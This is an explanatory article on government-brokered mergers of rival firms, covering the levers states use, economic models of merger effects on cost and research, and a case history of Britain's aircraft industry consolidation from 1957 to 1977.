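# State-brokered mergers of strategic industries, and proposals to merge US AI labs

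## What a state-brokered merger is and how governments bring one about

A state-brokered merger is a merger of rival firms that a government ordered, paid for, or made a condition of something the firms needed. Governments in Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States have brokered them in industries including aircraft, cars, steel, computers and memory chips. Often they hoped to create a national champion, a firm that a government builds up or protects so that it can compete with the largest foreign firms. Sometimes they wanted only rationalisation, cutting the number of firms, plants or product lines to remove duplication. Several more recent proposals would combine the competing US artificial intelligence (AI) companies into one national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

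In an ordinary merger, the owners choose their partner and price, and a competition authority decides only whether to allow the deal. That approval does not make the state a broker. Brokering a merger also differs from nationalisation, the transfer of a firm to state ownership, because a government can buy one firm without merging it with its rivals, and can arrange a merger without buying any of the firms. When British aircraft makers regrouped at the government's urging in 1960, a member of parliament asked whether the state would take shares in the new companies. The minister of aviation, Duncan Sandys, said no, according to Hansard (1960), the official record of parliamentary debates.

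In a research consortium, firms do research together but continue to sell competing products. One example is Japan's FONTAC project, in which NEC, Fujitsu and Oki Electric developed a large computer between 1962 and 1964 with up to 350 million yen in subsidies (Shimamoto 2021, *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*). The machine never went on sale, but each company used what it had learned in later products that competed with those of the other two.

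### Degrees of pressure

The strongest form of pressure is an order to merge. A legislature can pass a law that combines firms, or the state can order the merger as their owner, as China's SASAC does with the large, centrally controlled state enterprises it owns and supervises. A government can also make a merger the condition for a loan, contract or permit the firms need. The firms can refuse, but then they don't get it. Governments can also encourage mergers, with officials saying they would welcome them and leaving the rest to the firms.

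A merger is state-brokered only if the government does more than encourage it. In practice, governments tend to back their encouragement with firmer measures, as the Pentagon did at a 1993 dinner that the American defence industry later named the "Last Supper". According to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), the defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders. Perry showed them a graph indicating that there were more companies than the shrinking budget could support. He told them that the Pentagon would not direct any mergers but would reimburse some of the costs of restructuring. *The End of Merger Mania* (Kitfield, 1998) adds that the leaders were also told each market segment would support no more than two suppliers, where five or six had existed. Firms could merge, team up or go without contracts. A year earlier, another Pentagon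 official, Donald Yockey, had given executives much the same forecast but offered them neither encouragement nor money.

South Korea's petrochemical programme has a similar mixture. In August 2025 ten companies signed what the government called a voluntary agreement to cut the capacity of their naphtha crackers, the plants that turn a light oil product into ethylene and other raw materials for plastics. They aimed to cut 2.7 to 3.7 million tonnes, or 18 to 25 percent of the national total. But state help was conditional. Asia Economy's *Petrochemical Industry Agrees to Reduce NCC Capacity by Up to 25%* reported that the firms had to present their own restructuring plans before receiving any, and that "free riders" who waited for others to cut would get none.

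### The reasons governments give

Governments usually argue first that foreign rivals are bigger. When the British government announced a body to promote mergers in January 1966, it said that parts of British industry could not match the scale of integrated groups abroad (Hansard 1966). Six years earlier, Sandys had also pointed to rising development costs, since modern aircraft needed enormous design staffs and more capital than the existing firms could risk. Another argument is that research is duplicated, and a state that funds two teams to solve the same problem pays twice. Sandys accepted this only in part, and would not rule out supporting two overlapping projects if both had good commercial prospects.

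Shrinking orders made mergers urgent for both Sandys and Perry. The Clinton administration also had national security reasons, because it feared that a market left to itself would lose research and production that the military could not replace.

These reasons support different kinds of merger. The arguments from size and development cost favour a firm that produces more, because they rely on economies of scale, the fall in cost per unit as one producer's output grows. When orders are shrinking, a merger is meant to reduce the industry's output, as in the Korean programme. Lee (2026), in *Petrochemical overhaul faces renewed urgency as margins slide again*, put the expected growth in ethylene demand that year at about 6 million tonnes and the new capacity at roughly 9 million. Every producer would gain if another closed a plant, so each has a reason to wait. The case for a broker is easier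 to make here, because the firms face a coordination problem that none can solve alone.

Ministries may also plan mergers partly to get their budgets approved, and less because the industry needs them. Shimamoto found that Japan's finance ministry disliked spreading subsidies over many computer makers, so the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) needed a consolidation plan to justify its budget request.

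### The levers

A lever is something a government controls, such as orders, loans or permits, that it can use to make firms merge.

Where the state is the dominant buyer, its simplest way to bring about mergers is through its orders. It can decide how many firms survive by choosing which ones to buy from, and it needs no new law to do so. After the British regrouping of 1960, the government meant to concentrate its orders on five groups. The threat of losing orders is strongest against firms with few other customers, which American aircraft makers had become. Mullins reports that 66 percent of their output went to defence in 1985, up from 43 percent in 1977. A firm with a healthy civil or export business can refuse to merge. So can one that makes something the state cannot get elsewhere, and Sandys openly kept an exception for specialist requirements. Each merger also weakens this threat,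 because a buyer that has reduced five suppliers to two has fewer places to take its next order.

Governments can use money to encourage companies to merge. Launch aid is state money towards developing a new aircraft, which the maker repays from sales if the aircraft sells. Subsidised loans serve the same purpose in other industries. Time's *The Thankless Marriage Broker* called the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation (IRC) Britain's "official corporate marriage broker", and Hansard's *Industrial Reorganisation Corporation* shows that the IRC agreed to lend £25 million to British Leyland. S&P Global (2026) reported a far larger recent package in South Korea, with more than 2.1 trillion won ($1.46 billion) in aid for the merger of Lotte Chemical's Daesan plant with Hyundai Chemical, including up to 1 trillion won in new finance. In return, Lotte was to shut a cracker with a capacity of 1.1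 million tonnes a year, and the two parent companies were to put in 600 billion won each.

Firms seldom refuse state money, but they do bargain over it. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring*, 1997 testimony from Congress's audit office, traced the Pentagon's offer to pay restructuring costs partly to industry requests. Brookings' *Merger Mania*, a hostile account, attributes the offer to pressure from the chief executives of four contractors. The subsidy may therefore go to firms that would have merged without it. A state that has lent heavily to a company also has its own reasons to keep it in business. The company may then expect the state to cover its losses. This expectation, called a soft budget constraint, weakens the company's reason to control costs.

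Licences and foreign-currency permits cost the treasury nothing, and refusing one can stop a business outright. In postwar Japan, where importers needed official approval to obtain foreign currency, MITI allotted more of it to refiners that supplied more oil for petrochemicals. It also set a minimum size for new ethylene plants, hoping to limit the industry to a few large producers. But when a permit has a published standard, any company that meets the standard, or appears to, can get one. Shimamoto describes how Tonen Sekiyu Kagaku built small facilities for the regulated first stage of production and large ones for the later stages, then asked permission to correct the imbalance. A government also loses this power once it lifts its controls on trade and currency.

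State ownership may be a government's strongest means of bringing about a merger, because an owner can vote for it, but the departments involved may want different things. India has three state-backed infrastructure lenders with overlapping tasks, and Business Standard's *NaBFID, IIFCL, NIIF merger plan stuck amid inter-departmental reluctance* (2026) reported that a proposal to put them under common management had stalled within the government. When departments disagree, managers who dislike a merger can resist it with the support of just one department, without defying their owner.

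A government that controls bank credit can get a heavily indebted firm to comply within weeks. In December 1998, South Korea's creditor banks agreed to cut off whichever firm was to blame if the planned merger of Hyundai's and LG's chip businesses failed, and LG gave in after the banks refused it new credit, Newlands reported. The text of that agreement, the Financial Services Commission's *Agreement for the Restructuring of the Top 5 Chaebol* (1998), also points to a limit on this pressure. The five largest chaebol, or family-run conglomerates, held over 30 percent of all loans, so a bank that ruined one of them could ruin itself. Firms can also protect themselves by paying down debt or borrowing abroad. The pressure of 1998 did not always produce a deal, and an exchange of Samsung's car business for Daewoo's electronics business collapsed, according to Tech Monitor.

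Unlike the other levers, antitrust clearance influences only firms that already want to merge. A government can make clearance faster or more certain. Seoul cut the length of merger reviews from 120 days to 90 for its petrochemical firms, and in the United States the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, can give firms a limited defence against antitrust suits. Whether a ministry can promise clearance depends on how independent the competition authority is. South Korea's authority cleared the Daesan merger in August 2026 with conditions. 이 (2026), in *석화 구조조정 '대산 1호' 조건부 통과…NCC 통폐합, 경쟁제한 문턱 넘어*, reported that the deal would cut the number of makers of two common plastics from four to three, and that for five years the merged company must keep changes in its domestic prices for them within the range of changes in export prices. British ministers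 likewise told parliament in 1966 that mergers proposed by the IRC would not be exempt from merger law (Hansard, 1966). Foreign authorities may also review a merger. The Hyundai–LG chip merger went before regulators in the United States and the European Union, according to SK hynix's *Hyundai Receives 91.22 Million LG Semicon Shares on July 7*.

The last lever is a threat, either to nationalise a firm or to exclude it from whatever the merged firms will receive. Nationalisation frightens owners only if they believe the legislature would vote for it and pay them badly. The owners of a loss-making company might even welcome a fair price. Exclusion is easier to carry out, but firms can test the threat by waiting. The Korean companies were to submit their plans by the end of 2025. *대산 1호 출범···석화 구조조정, 마지막 퍼즐은 LG화학* (김, 2026) reported the launch of the merged Daesan company in September 2026 and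 described LG Chem's decision as the missing piece. *골든타임 놓치지 말아야"···김정관, 석유화학 사업재편 촉구* (김, 2026) reported that in late November the industry minister was still urging chief executives to conclude their talks before the year ended. Defiance does not explain all of this delay, since Lee also lists disputes over the value of plants, agreements with existing partners and regulatory limits, any of which can hold up a merger that both sides want.

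### The counterfactual and the kinds of evidence

To judge such a merger, one has to estimate what would have happened to the same firms without it. This was hard in the American defence mergers, even though Pentagon auditors reviewed the savings. Contractors could recover their restructuring costs only if they showed that the Pentagon would save more than it paid. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998), a later report with the same title as the testimony, examined seven combinations for which the Pentagon expected $4.81 in savings for every dollar of cost. At one Lockheed Martin site, about $489 million of the accepted savings came from better business practices. Company officials acknowledged that they could have made some of these improvements without the restructuring, though they thought the merger had helped to overcome internal resistance. The auditors had not considered whether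 the savings depended on the restructuring. The antitrust agencies did consider this in their own reviews, and counted only savings that the firms were unlikely to achieve without merging.

The firms might also have merged without the dinner. Mullins argues that they would have, citing a study by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield that reached the same conclusion and earlier work by Nayantara Hensel, who found that defence mergers followed mergers across the whole economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. This is good evidence against the popular story that one dinner reshaped the industry, but weaker evidence about any single merger. Mullins allows that official encouragement may have sped up the process and spared some deals an antitrust challenge they deserved.

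Nobody can observe what would have happened without a state-brokered merger, and each kind of evidence offers a different substitute. Economic theory predicts the outcome without a merger from assumptions about how firms compete. Case histories show how a government brought about a merger and what followed, but governments often choose firms that are already in trouble, so the merger may have contributed little to a later failure. Cross-country studies compare a merged industry with one whose rivals stayed separate, but the countries differ in many other ways. Statistical studies compare many firms at once, but often use mergers in which no government took part. Evaluations of joint research programmes measure what rivals can gain from cooperating while they still compete, an option that a merger rules out. Legal analysis can establish what a government has the power to do, but not whether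 it should do it. Forecasts about a national AGI project have the weakest basis, because there is no earlier AGI project to compare it with.

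## Theory: what economic models predict when rivals are combined

An economic model's results are only as reliable as its assumptions about how firms compete, what their costs are and what buyers will pay. But working through a model shows which assumptions a government relies on when it asks rivals to combine.

### The savings a merger can bring

The main argument for merging is that it lowers costs. Where a production line is expensive to set up, there are economies of scale, because a single firm can spread the expense over the industry's whole output. In aircraft and other complex goods, unit cost also falls as a firm gains experience, which is called the learning curve. If every doubling of the number built cuts unit cost by 20 percent, a firm that has built 300 aircraft has costs about 30 percent below those of a firm that has built 100. *Collusion, mergers, and related antitrust issues*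 (Asker and Nocke, 2021) cites a study that found more learning of this kind after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

A merger can also save the cost of duplicated research. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission recommended letting merging firms plead an "innovation defence". Lefouili and Madio write in *Mergers and Investments* (2025) that the report justified this on the grounds that firms in some sectors need to pool resources to compete globally.

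### A worked example

Suppose three firms make an identical product at a unit cost of 10, and the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output. Each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given, a setup economists call Cournot competition. A firm's best output is (90 − its rivals' output) ÷ 2, so each firm makes 22.5 units. The price is 32.5, and each firm earns a profit of (32.5 − 10) × 22.5 = 506.25.

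Then two of the firms merge. Separately, each ignored how its extra output lowered the price the other received. The merged firm takes this into account and makes less than the two did separately, and the outsider responds by making more. Each of the two remaining firms makes 30 units and earns 900, at a price of 40. The partners earned 1,012.5 between them before the merger, so they have lost 112.5, while the outsider has gained 393.75.

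Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out this result, which economists now call the merger paradox. Large mergers may not raise profits either, since in an industry of five such firms, a merger of four would only break even. The paradox suggests why a state may have to push firms to merge, as each would rather stay out and let the others do so. It is also a problem for a government that wants a national champion, because merging the two domestic firms shifts profit abroad if the outsider is foreign.

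The partners will refuse to merge unless doing so cuts their unit cost from 10 to about 7.3. Learning alone would not cut it that far, because the merged firm produces only about a third more than either partner did, which on the 20 percent curve lowers unit cost to about 9.1. To keep the price from rising for buyers, the saving would have to be larger still. Asker and Nocke describe a test devised by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, under which the price rises unless the merged firm's margin, at the old price and output, at least equals the sum of the partners' old margins. Each partner had a margin of 22.5, so the merged firm would need a margin of 45, but at the old price of 32.5 its margin could not exceed 32.5 even if its costs fell to zero.

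The paradox depends on the assumption that firms choose quantities, which fits industries such as steel, where firms commit to capacity in advance. In the model in *The Price and Variety Effects of Horizontal Mergers* (2024), by contrast, mergers raise prices and every firm's profit. Firms in such an industry would merge without state pressure if they were allowed to.

If all three firms merge, their joint profit rises from 1,518.75 to 2,025, but buyers lose more than the firms gain. In the table, consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they do pay, and total welfare is consumer surplus plus industry profit.

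| Firms | Price | Output | Industry profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 32.5 | 67.5 | 1,518.75 | 2,278.13 | 3,796.88 |
| Two | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| One | 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,012.50 | 3,037.50 |

The full merger therefore lowers total welfare by about 759. Lower production costs cannot make up for this, because even with a unit cost of zero, the single firm would bring total welfare to only 3,750, still less than with three firms. Ending duplicated research could make up for it. If each firm spends the same fixed sum on the same research, the merger saves two of the three sums. That covers the loss if the sum is at least 380, or three-quarters of what each firm earns before paying for research. If the sum were above 506, the market could not support three firms anyway.

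If the firms could share the research without merging, the saving would not count in the merger's favour. The result could also change if the government cares only about its own citizens. If the firms export everything they make, foreigners pay the higher price and the country gains 506.25 from the merger.

### Research as a gamble

The example treats two of the three research programmes as waste, which makes sense if the research is certain to work. If it may fail, the extra programmes raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose three independent teams each have a 40 percent chance of success. All three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so at least one succeeds 78.4 percent of the time. A single merged team would have more people and could pool what the three had learned, but to match them it would need a 78.4 percent chance of success, nearly twice what each team had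 alone.

The advantage shrinks if the teams try similar approaches. Suppose all three rely on the same principle, which has an even chance of being sound, and each team has an 80 percent chance of success if the principle is sound. Each team still has a 40 percent chance alone, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 49.6 percent, because half the time they all fail for the same reason. The third team adds less than two percentage points.

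Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied when parallel projects are worth their cost. He argues in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that the case for them is clearest when the air force wants a large advance, doesn't know which design is best and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design needs $100 million and 50 months.

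With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months, because the air force is less likely to end up with a poor design. A third prototype adds $2.8 million and saves about four more months. Nelson thought the third worthwhile if a month's delay cost $1 million.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in turn, and stopping at the first good one, has an expected cost of only $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. Duplication therefore saves time in this example, and how much duplication is worthwhile depends on the value of having the aircraft sooner.

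One organisation can pursue several lines of research in parallel. The US atomic bomb programme initially backed five ways of producing fissile material and took four into production. Scherer notes that the methods' ranking by perceived promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. A merged firm could also keep several teams, but it may not want to. In one group of models that Lefouili and Madio review, the owner of two laboratories spends less on research than two rivals would, because a second success would take sales from the first. In another model, the owner closes one laboratory and concentrates on the other. This can raise the chance of success if extra spending in the remaining laboratory is nearly as productive as earlier spending.

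*Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity* (Gilbert, 2019) finds that mergers often, but not always, reduce the number of projects, and that the effect shrinks quickly as the number of rivals grows. *Shedding Some Light on the Dark Matter of Competition* (Kern and Ackermann) warns that even if every team survives, a merger may align research programmes that used to differ. The teams would then be closer to the 49.6 percent case than to the 78.4 percent one. US officials had a similar worry when they opposed a merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998. According to *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), their main concern was losing different approaches, because the Pentagon paid for most of the research.

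Competition can also produce too much duplication, as in a model by Tandon. *The Effect of Mergers on Innovation*, by Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, finds that mergers are more desirable when research is highly uncertain. In their model, two firms work on a single line of research that may lead nowhere, and each is tempted to hold back and learn from the other's attempts. A merged firm has no rival to wait for, so it makes the first breakthrough sooner. Nelson considers a different kind of uncertainty, in which an air force does not know which of several designs is best, so the two results need not conflict.

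### The incentive to innovate

These calculations mostly take each team's effort as given, but a firm without rivals may not try as hard. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose an invention cuts unit cost from 10 to 4 in the example above. The monopolist's profit rises from 2,025 to 2,304, a gain of 279. In a perfectly competitive industry, the price would be 10 and customers would buy 90 units, so the inventor could charge a royalty of 6 per unit and collect 540.

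The monopolist gains less because it makes only about half as many units. If an invention is large enough to make the old method irrelevant, the monopolist's gain is smaller by the whole profit it was already earning. Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the industry or invent. This roughly describes a national champion with a protected home market, but not one that must compete with foreign firms.

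Lefouili and Madio describe a similar effect in mergers that leave some rivals in place. In a model where research lowers production costs, the merged firm produces less and so invests less in research, while the remaining rivals invest more. If those rivals are foreign, the merger again benefits foreign firms.

The usual reply to Arrow is Joseph Schumpeter's earlier argument, from 1942, that large firms with some market power have more means to innovate and a better chance of keeping the reward. The example partly supports this. If one of the three firms makes the invention and keeps it to itself, its profit rises by 223, less than the monopolist's 279, because it can use the cheaper process only on its own output. If it also licenses the process to its two rivals for a royalty of 6 per unit, its profit rises by 475. So whether a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a competing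 firm depends on how much of the invention's value the competing firm can capture.

Shapiro (2012) argues in *Competition and Innovation* that the two positions are compatible, because firms innovate more when they have sales to win or protect and when they can keep the reward. He would presume harm when two of very few research rivals merge, unless they could show that the merger improved their ability to innovate or to profit from innovation. The US Federal Trade Commission was more permissive in 2004, when it declined to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms pursuing enzyme replacement for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Arrow's ranking can also reverse when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper process. In the *Product Innovation Incentives* model, a monopolist that would sell both the old product and the new one has more reason to develop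 a better product than a firm that would have to compete against the old one.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined the two effects in one model. As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, in an inverted U. Firms that are level with each other innovate to get ahead, but those far behind give up because catching up would earn them too little. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in British firms' US patents.

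If the curve is right, a merger might help innovation where competition is very intense and harm it where competition is already weak. Merging all the firms in a closed market would put the industry at the uncompetitive end of the curve, wherever it began. But the curve is an uncertain guide to mergers. Lefouili and Madio point out that research of this kind measures competition by the number of rivals or the similarity of their products, and neither captures what happens when two firms start making decisions together.

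### The soft budget constraint

The firms in these models bear their own losses. Around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state firms in socialist economies did not, and he called this a "soft budget constraint". Later economists explained it partly by a government's inability to keep a promise to withhold further funding. Suppose the state puts 100 into a project, then learns that the project needs another 60 and will bring in only 80. The project was not worth starting at a total cost of 160. But once the 100 is gone, it makes sense to spend 60 to get 80, so the state pays. Managers who expect this have little reason to abandon a bad project.

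A merger can soften the constraint further. A government with three suppliers can let one fail and buy from the others, but a government with only one may lose the whole industry if that supplier fails. A merger that makes a weak firm profitable would have the opposite effect, since the firm would no longer need rescuing.

Arrow saw a related problem in cost-plus contracts, under which the military pays a firm's costs and adds a fee. Like insurance, they reduce the incentive to avoid losses. Charles Hitch, also of RAND, described the effect on aircraft procurement in a comment published with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money, and the winner of a flying competition received the production contract. By the early 1960s, the air force usually chose a design on paper and paid the winner to develop it. Competition ended once the design was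 chosen, and the air force then had to supervise the company closely, partly because it had no other supplier for that aircraft. Hitch accepted that companies could no longer risk development costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, and he offered no practical alternative.

### Integration and politics

The models treat the merged firm as a single organisation from the first day. Real firms have to combine product lines, computer systems and engineering teams, and may lose people they need in the process. If the two-firm merger in the example cut unit cost to 7, the partners would earn only 11.5 more per period than they did apart, and even a modest integration cost could cancel that gain for years. The parts of a company also do not always act as one. Asker and Nocke cite a study in which related business units took only partial account of each other's profits.

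The models also leave out politics. In them, the merged firm closes duplicate plants and laboratories whenever this saves money, but ministers may have promised to protect jobs in particular towns. If a government merges all three firms in the example and then keeps every laboratory working on the same research, the price still rises to 55 and the duplicated cost remains, so nothing offsets the welfare loss of 759.

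## Case history: British aircraft makers, 1957 to 1977

In the late 1950s Britain had about twenty aircraft makers, and most of their work was military. Between 1957 and 1960 ministers used government contracts to get the larger firms to merge into a few groups, without passing a law or buying any shares. The two biggest groups stayed separate until 1977, when Parliament nationalised and merged them.

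### Fewer orders and one large contract

In April 1957 Duncan Sandys, the minister of defence, published a white paper that made nuclear deterrence the basis of British defence policy. Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through* lists several advanced fighters that the government cancelled, including Hawker Siddeley's P.1121 and Saunders-Roe's SR.177. The government also stopped developing new manned fighters, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society.

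Three months later the minister of supply, Aubrey Jones, explained what this meant for the industry in a secret Cabinet memorandum, *The Aircraft Industry* (1957). Jones wrote that the US military had ordered more than 850 of its version of one Boeing airliner, while the Royal Air Force (RAF) had ordered 20 Britannias and 13 Comets for transport. American makers could therefore spread development costs over far more aircraft. British makers had also relied on military work to test new engines before using them in airliners, and much of that work was now ending. Jones proposed that the government use its "power both of persuasion and of contracts" to make the firms fewer and larger. He hoped that larger firms would eventually pay for most new airliners themselves.

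The ministry had one big contract left to offer, for a low-flying bomber and reconnaissance aircraft later named TSR-2. BAE Systems' *BAC TSR-2* explains that the ministry would give the work only to a group of companies. Vickers-Armstrongs and English Electric had submitted the two leading designs, and Thunder and Lightnings' *British Aircraft Corporation TSR2* adds that they could have the contract only if they produced a joint design. In January 1959 the government named Vickers the main contractor and English Electric its subcontractor.

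Some firms had begun looking for partners before then. In December 1957 the *Daily Mail* reported that Hawker Siddeley and Bristol were preparing a £250 million merger (reproduced in *Aircraft Merger*, Papers Past). Bristol's aircraft business eventually joined the rival group instead.

### Sandys's policy of 1960

Sandys became minister of aviation in October 1959 and announced his policy on 15 February 1960, in answer to two parliamentary questions. Hansard records that he had suggested the industry form five groups: two making airframes and guided weapons, one making helicopters and two making engines. After four months the regrouping was "virtually completed". Orders would go mainly to these groups, but Sandys allowed exceptions for specialised requirements, such as a small aircraft that none of them made, and for reasons of social or public policy.

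He also offered more launch aid. The state might contribute to development and tooling, share the risk of building aircraft before airlines had ordered them, and help pay for proving a new type and bringing it into service. Its share of sales proceeds would depend partly on how much risk it had taken.

All of this was ministerial policy, and no Act compelled the firms to merge. When members of parliament asked for a white paper, Sandys did not think one appropriate. The firms had agreed to merge before they knew how much public money they would receive. Sandys could not yet give a figure, and six weeks later he was still waiting for the groups' proposals. One member complained that the "large carrot of Government aid" had been dangling for a long time (Hansard (1960)).

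Stewart (1960), in *Requiem for an Aircraft Industry*, pointed out the danger in this. Within months the prime minister had moved Sandys to another post, and Sandys's successor, Peter Thorneycroft, wanted to reduce government spending. Stewart also thought the ministry used orders to punish firms that stayed independent. It ordered 30 Gnat trainers from Folland only after the company had joined Hawker Siddeley and its strong-willed head, W. E. W. Petter, had left. Stewart was a fierce critic of the ministry, and the timing alone doesn't prove its motive. But Handley Page, which refused to merge, received no government assistance between the reorganisation and 1966. That year a Labour minister accused the previous Conservative governments of denying it support as a matter of doctrine.

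### Who joined which group

English Electric and Vickers-Armstrongs each took 40 percent of the new British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), and Bristol took 20 percent. BAC then bought 70 percent of Hunting Aircraft, according to the Science Museum Group's *British Aircraft Corporation*. Hawker Siddeley had owned Hawker, Avro, Gloster and Armstrong Whitworth since 1935. It added Folland in 1959, then de Havilland and Blackburn in 1960, according to BAE Systems' *Hawker Siddeley*.

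Westland, already the largest helicopter maker in western Europe, bought Bristol's helicopter division (N.Z. Press Association's *Manufacture of Aircraft*). The two engine groups were Rolls-Royce and Bristol Siddeley, which Bristol and Hawker Siddeley owned jointly. Bristol's businesses ended up in three of the five groups. Besides Handley Page, the main firm left outside the groups was Short Brothers in Belfast, in which the government already held 70 percent.

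The new groups were slow to combine their operations. BAC's member companies kept making their existing designs under their own names, and the three parent companies remained its owners. BAC did not turn the members into divisions of a single operating company until October 1963, and the divisions stayed at their old sites in Filton, Preston, Luton and Weybridge. Hawker Siddeley's firms also kept their names until 1963. BAC made some savings by closing sites. It had closed Bristol's site at Bournemouth by September 1963 and closed its Cardiff site and Hunting's Luton factory in 1966, according to *British Aircraft Corporation*, a history of the company's sites.

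The TSR-2 project brought two of BAC's design teams together sooner, but on awkward terms. English Electric and Vickers owned equal shares of BAC, yet English Electric was Vickers's subcontractor on the group's most important project. It is hard to tell how much this arrangement harmed the project. BAE Systems, the successor to both airframe groups, attributes the delays in flight testing to the engines and a retracting undercarriage, and neither problem was clearly caused by the shared management.

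### The cancellations of 1965

TSR-2 first flew in September 1964. A Labour government took office the next month and soon cancelled three military aircraft. It estimated that Britain had spent £4 million on the HS.681 transport, £25 million on the P.1154 vertical take-off fighter and £195 million on TSR-2 (Hansard (1965)). Cancellations had become far more expensive. The Swift fighter, which an earlier government cancelled in 1955, had cost £22 million.

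The government planned to buy 50 American F-111s in place of TSR-2. The aviation minister, Frederick Mulley, later compared the costs (Hansard, 1966). Fifty TSR-2s would have cost at least £475 million, or £9.5 million each. The government had already spent about £125 million of that total, so the choice was between spending another £350 million on TSR-2s and spending £150 million, including interest, on 50 F-111s.

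Mulley's £125 million is £70 million less than the estimate in the earlier list. Even if the whole difference was the cost of ending contracts, the F-111s would still have been £130 million cheaper. But the government never got the cheaper aircraft, because it cancelled the F-111s as well in 1968 (Moore, *F-111K*).

### The Plowden report

In December 1964 the government appointed a committee under Lord Plowden to decide what place the aircraft industry should have in the economy. The committee reported a year later, and Mulley summarised its findings for the House of Commons in February 1966 (Hansard, 1966). Its main conclusion was that the British market was too small to carry the cost of developing modern aircraft. It recommended developing them with other European countries and buying the largest and most complex types from the United States. It also recommended reducing state support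 to the level that comparable industries received.

The committee also recommended that the state take shares in the two airframe groups. Jones, who in 1957 had proposed using contracts to reshape the industry, was now on the committee and dissented from this recommendation. The members thought merging the groups could save money, but that it was too early to decide.

Robert Carr, who spoke for the Conservative opposition, complained that the government had rushed the committee, which had time to visit only one aircraft factory. This makes its judgment of the groups' efficiency less reliable than its conclusion about the market, which rests on the number of aircraft that Britain bought and the cost of developing them.

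Mulley expected the industry's workforce to fall from about 250,000 to no more than 200,000 by 1970. The cancellations at first had less effect than many had feared. Employment fell from 269,000 in September 1964 to 256,000 in August 1966, according to figures Mulley gave in November 1966 (Hansard). He also reported that the industry's return on capital had fallen from 22.8 percent in 1951 to 6.3 percent in 1964.

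Exports, by contrast, were over £100 million in 1957 and over £150 million in 1960, fell to just under £100 million in 1964, then recovered to £145 million in 1965 and about £200 million in 1966. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Carr noted that almost all the aircraft then on order came from decisions made at least five years earlier, so the recovery is weak evidence that the mergers helped.

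### Taking turns

Sandys had kept two airframe groups and two engine groups partly so that they would compete. Hayward argues in *Britain and the Political Economy of European Military Aerospace Collaboration, 1960–2023* that the groups ended up taking turns for government-funded work. He calls this "Buggins Turn", a British expression for giving a job to whoever is next in line. Mulley used the same phrase in 1966. He admitted that the government had considered many things besides which group was better suited to the work when it awarded contracts.

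As aircraft became more expensive, the government ordered fewer types. A group that lost one competition might have no work for its designers for years. If the government wanted both groups to survive, it had to give the next project to the loser, and both groups could expect this. This created a form of soft budget constraint, even though there were still two suppliers.

The two parties drew different lessons. Mulley concluded that Britain needed only one main airframe company. Carr wanted the government to place each order on merit and accept the consequences, which might include a merger that the firms chose themselves. He also doubted that another merger would help while each group still had so much to combine internally. Mulley replied that Carr's own party had forced the earlier mergers and introduced the turn-taking.

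### From the failed merger to nationalisation

In November 1966 Mulley announced that the government wanted to merge BAC with Hawker Siddeley's airframe business and take a substantial minority stake in the new company. Tony Benn, whom the Science Museum Group credits with this plan, inherited it when the technology ministry took over Mulley's department. The talks began with a valuation of the two businesses, which was slow because neither was listed on the stock exchange. In December 1967 Benn suspended the talks, telling parliament that the government was reviewing its policies after the devaluation of the pound, though he still thought a merger desirable (Hansard (1967)). They had not resumed by November 1968 (Hansard (1968)).

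Devaluation may not have been the only obstacle. According to the Science Museum Group, BAC's parent companies were unlikely to sell it, because its One-Eleven airliner was doing well and it had won a large defence contract from Saudi Arabia. The government was also in a weaker position than in 1960, when Sandys could threaten to leave a firm out of the favoured groups. By 1966 there were only two large airframe makers, both of which had full order books and were busy with government projects. Refusing to give them work would have hurt the RAF too.

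The engine makers merged without waiting for the government. In 1966 Rolls-Royce bought the Bristol Aeroplane Company, which owned half of Bristol Siddeley, and bought the other half from Hawker Siddeley. Bull (1966) noted in *In the Air* that most people had expected the airframe companies to merge first. Mulley welcomed the deal but called it a commercial merger. The deal gave Britain a single large engine maker, but that company went bankrupt in 1971.

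Under the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act, the state took over BAC, Hawker Siddeley's aviation and missile businesses and the much smaller Scottish Aviation on 29 April 1977, and combined them as British Aerospace. BAC opposed the merger, but this time the law required it. A later government privatised British Aerospace between 1981 and 1985, according to the RAF Museum's *Records of the British Aviation Industry*.

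### Why the groups struggled

One explanation is that the firms merged too late. Hayward calls the reorganisation belated and says the two airframe groups were still short of resources. American makers had already built up their lead in the 1950s, and a group formed in 1960 had little time to develop anything before the cancellations of 1965. But an earlier merger would have helped mainly by ending duplicated design work sooner, and would not have persuaded the RAF to buy more aircraft.

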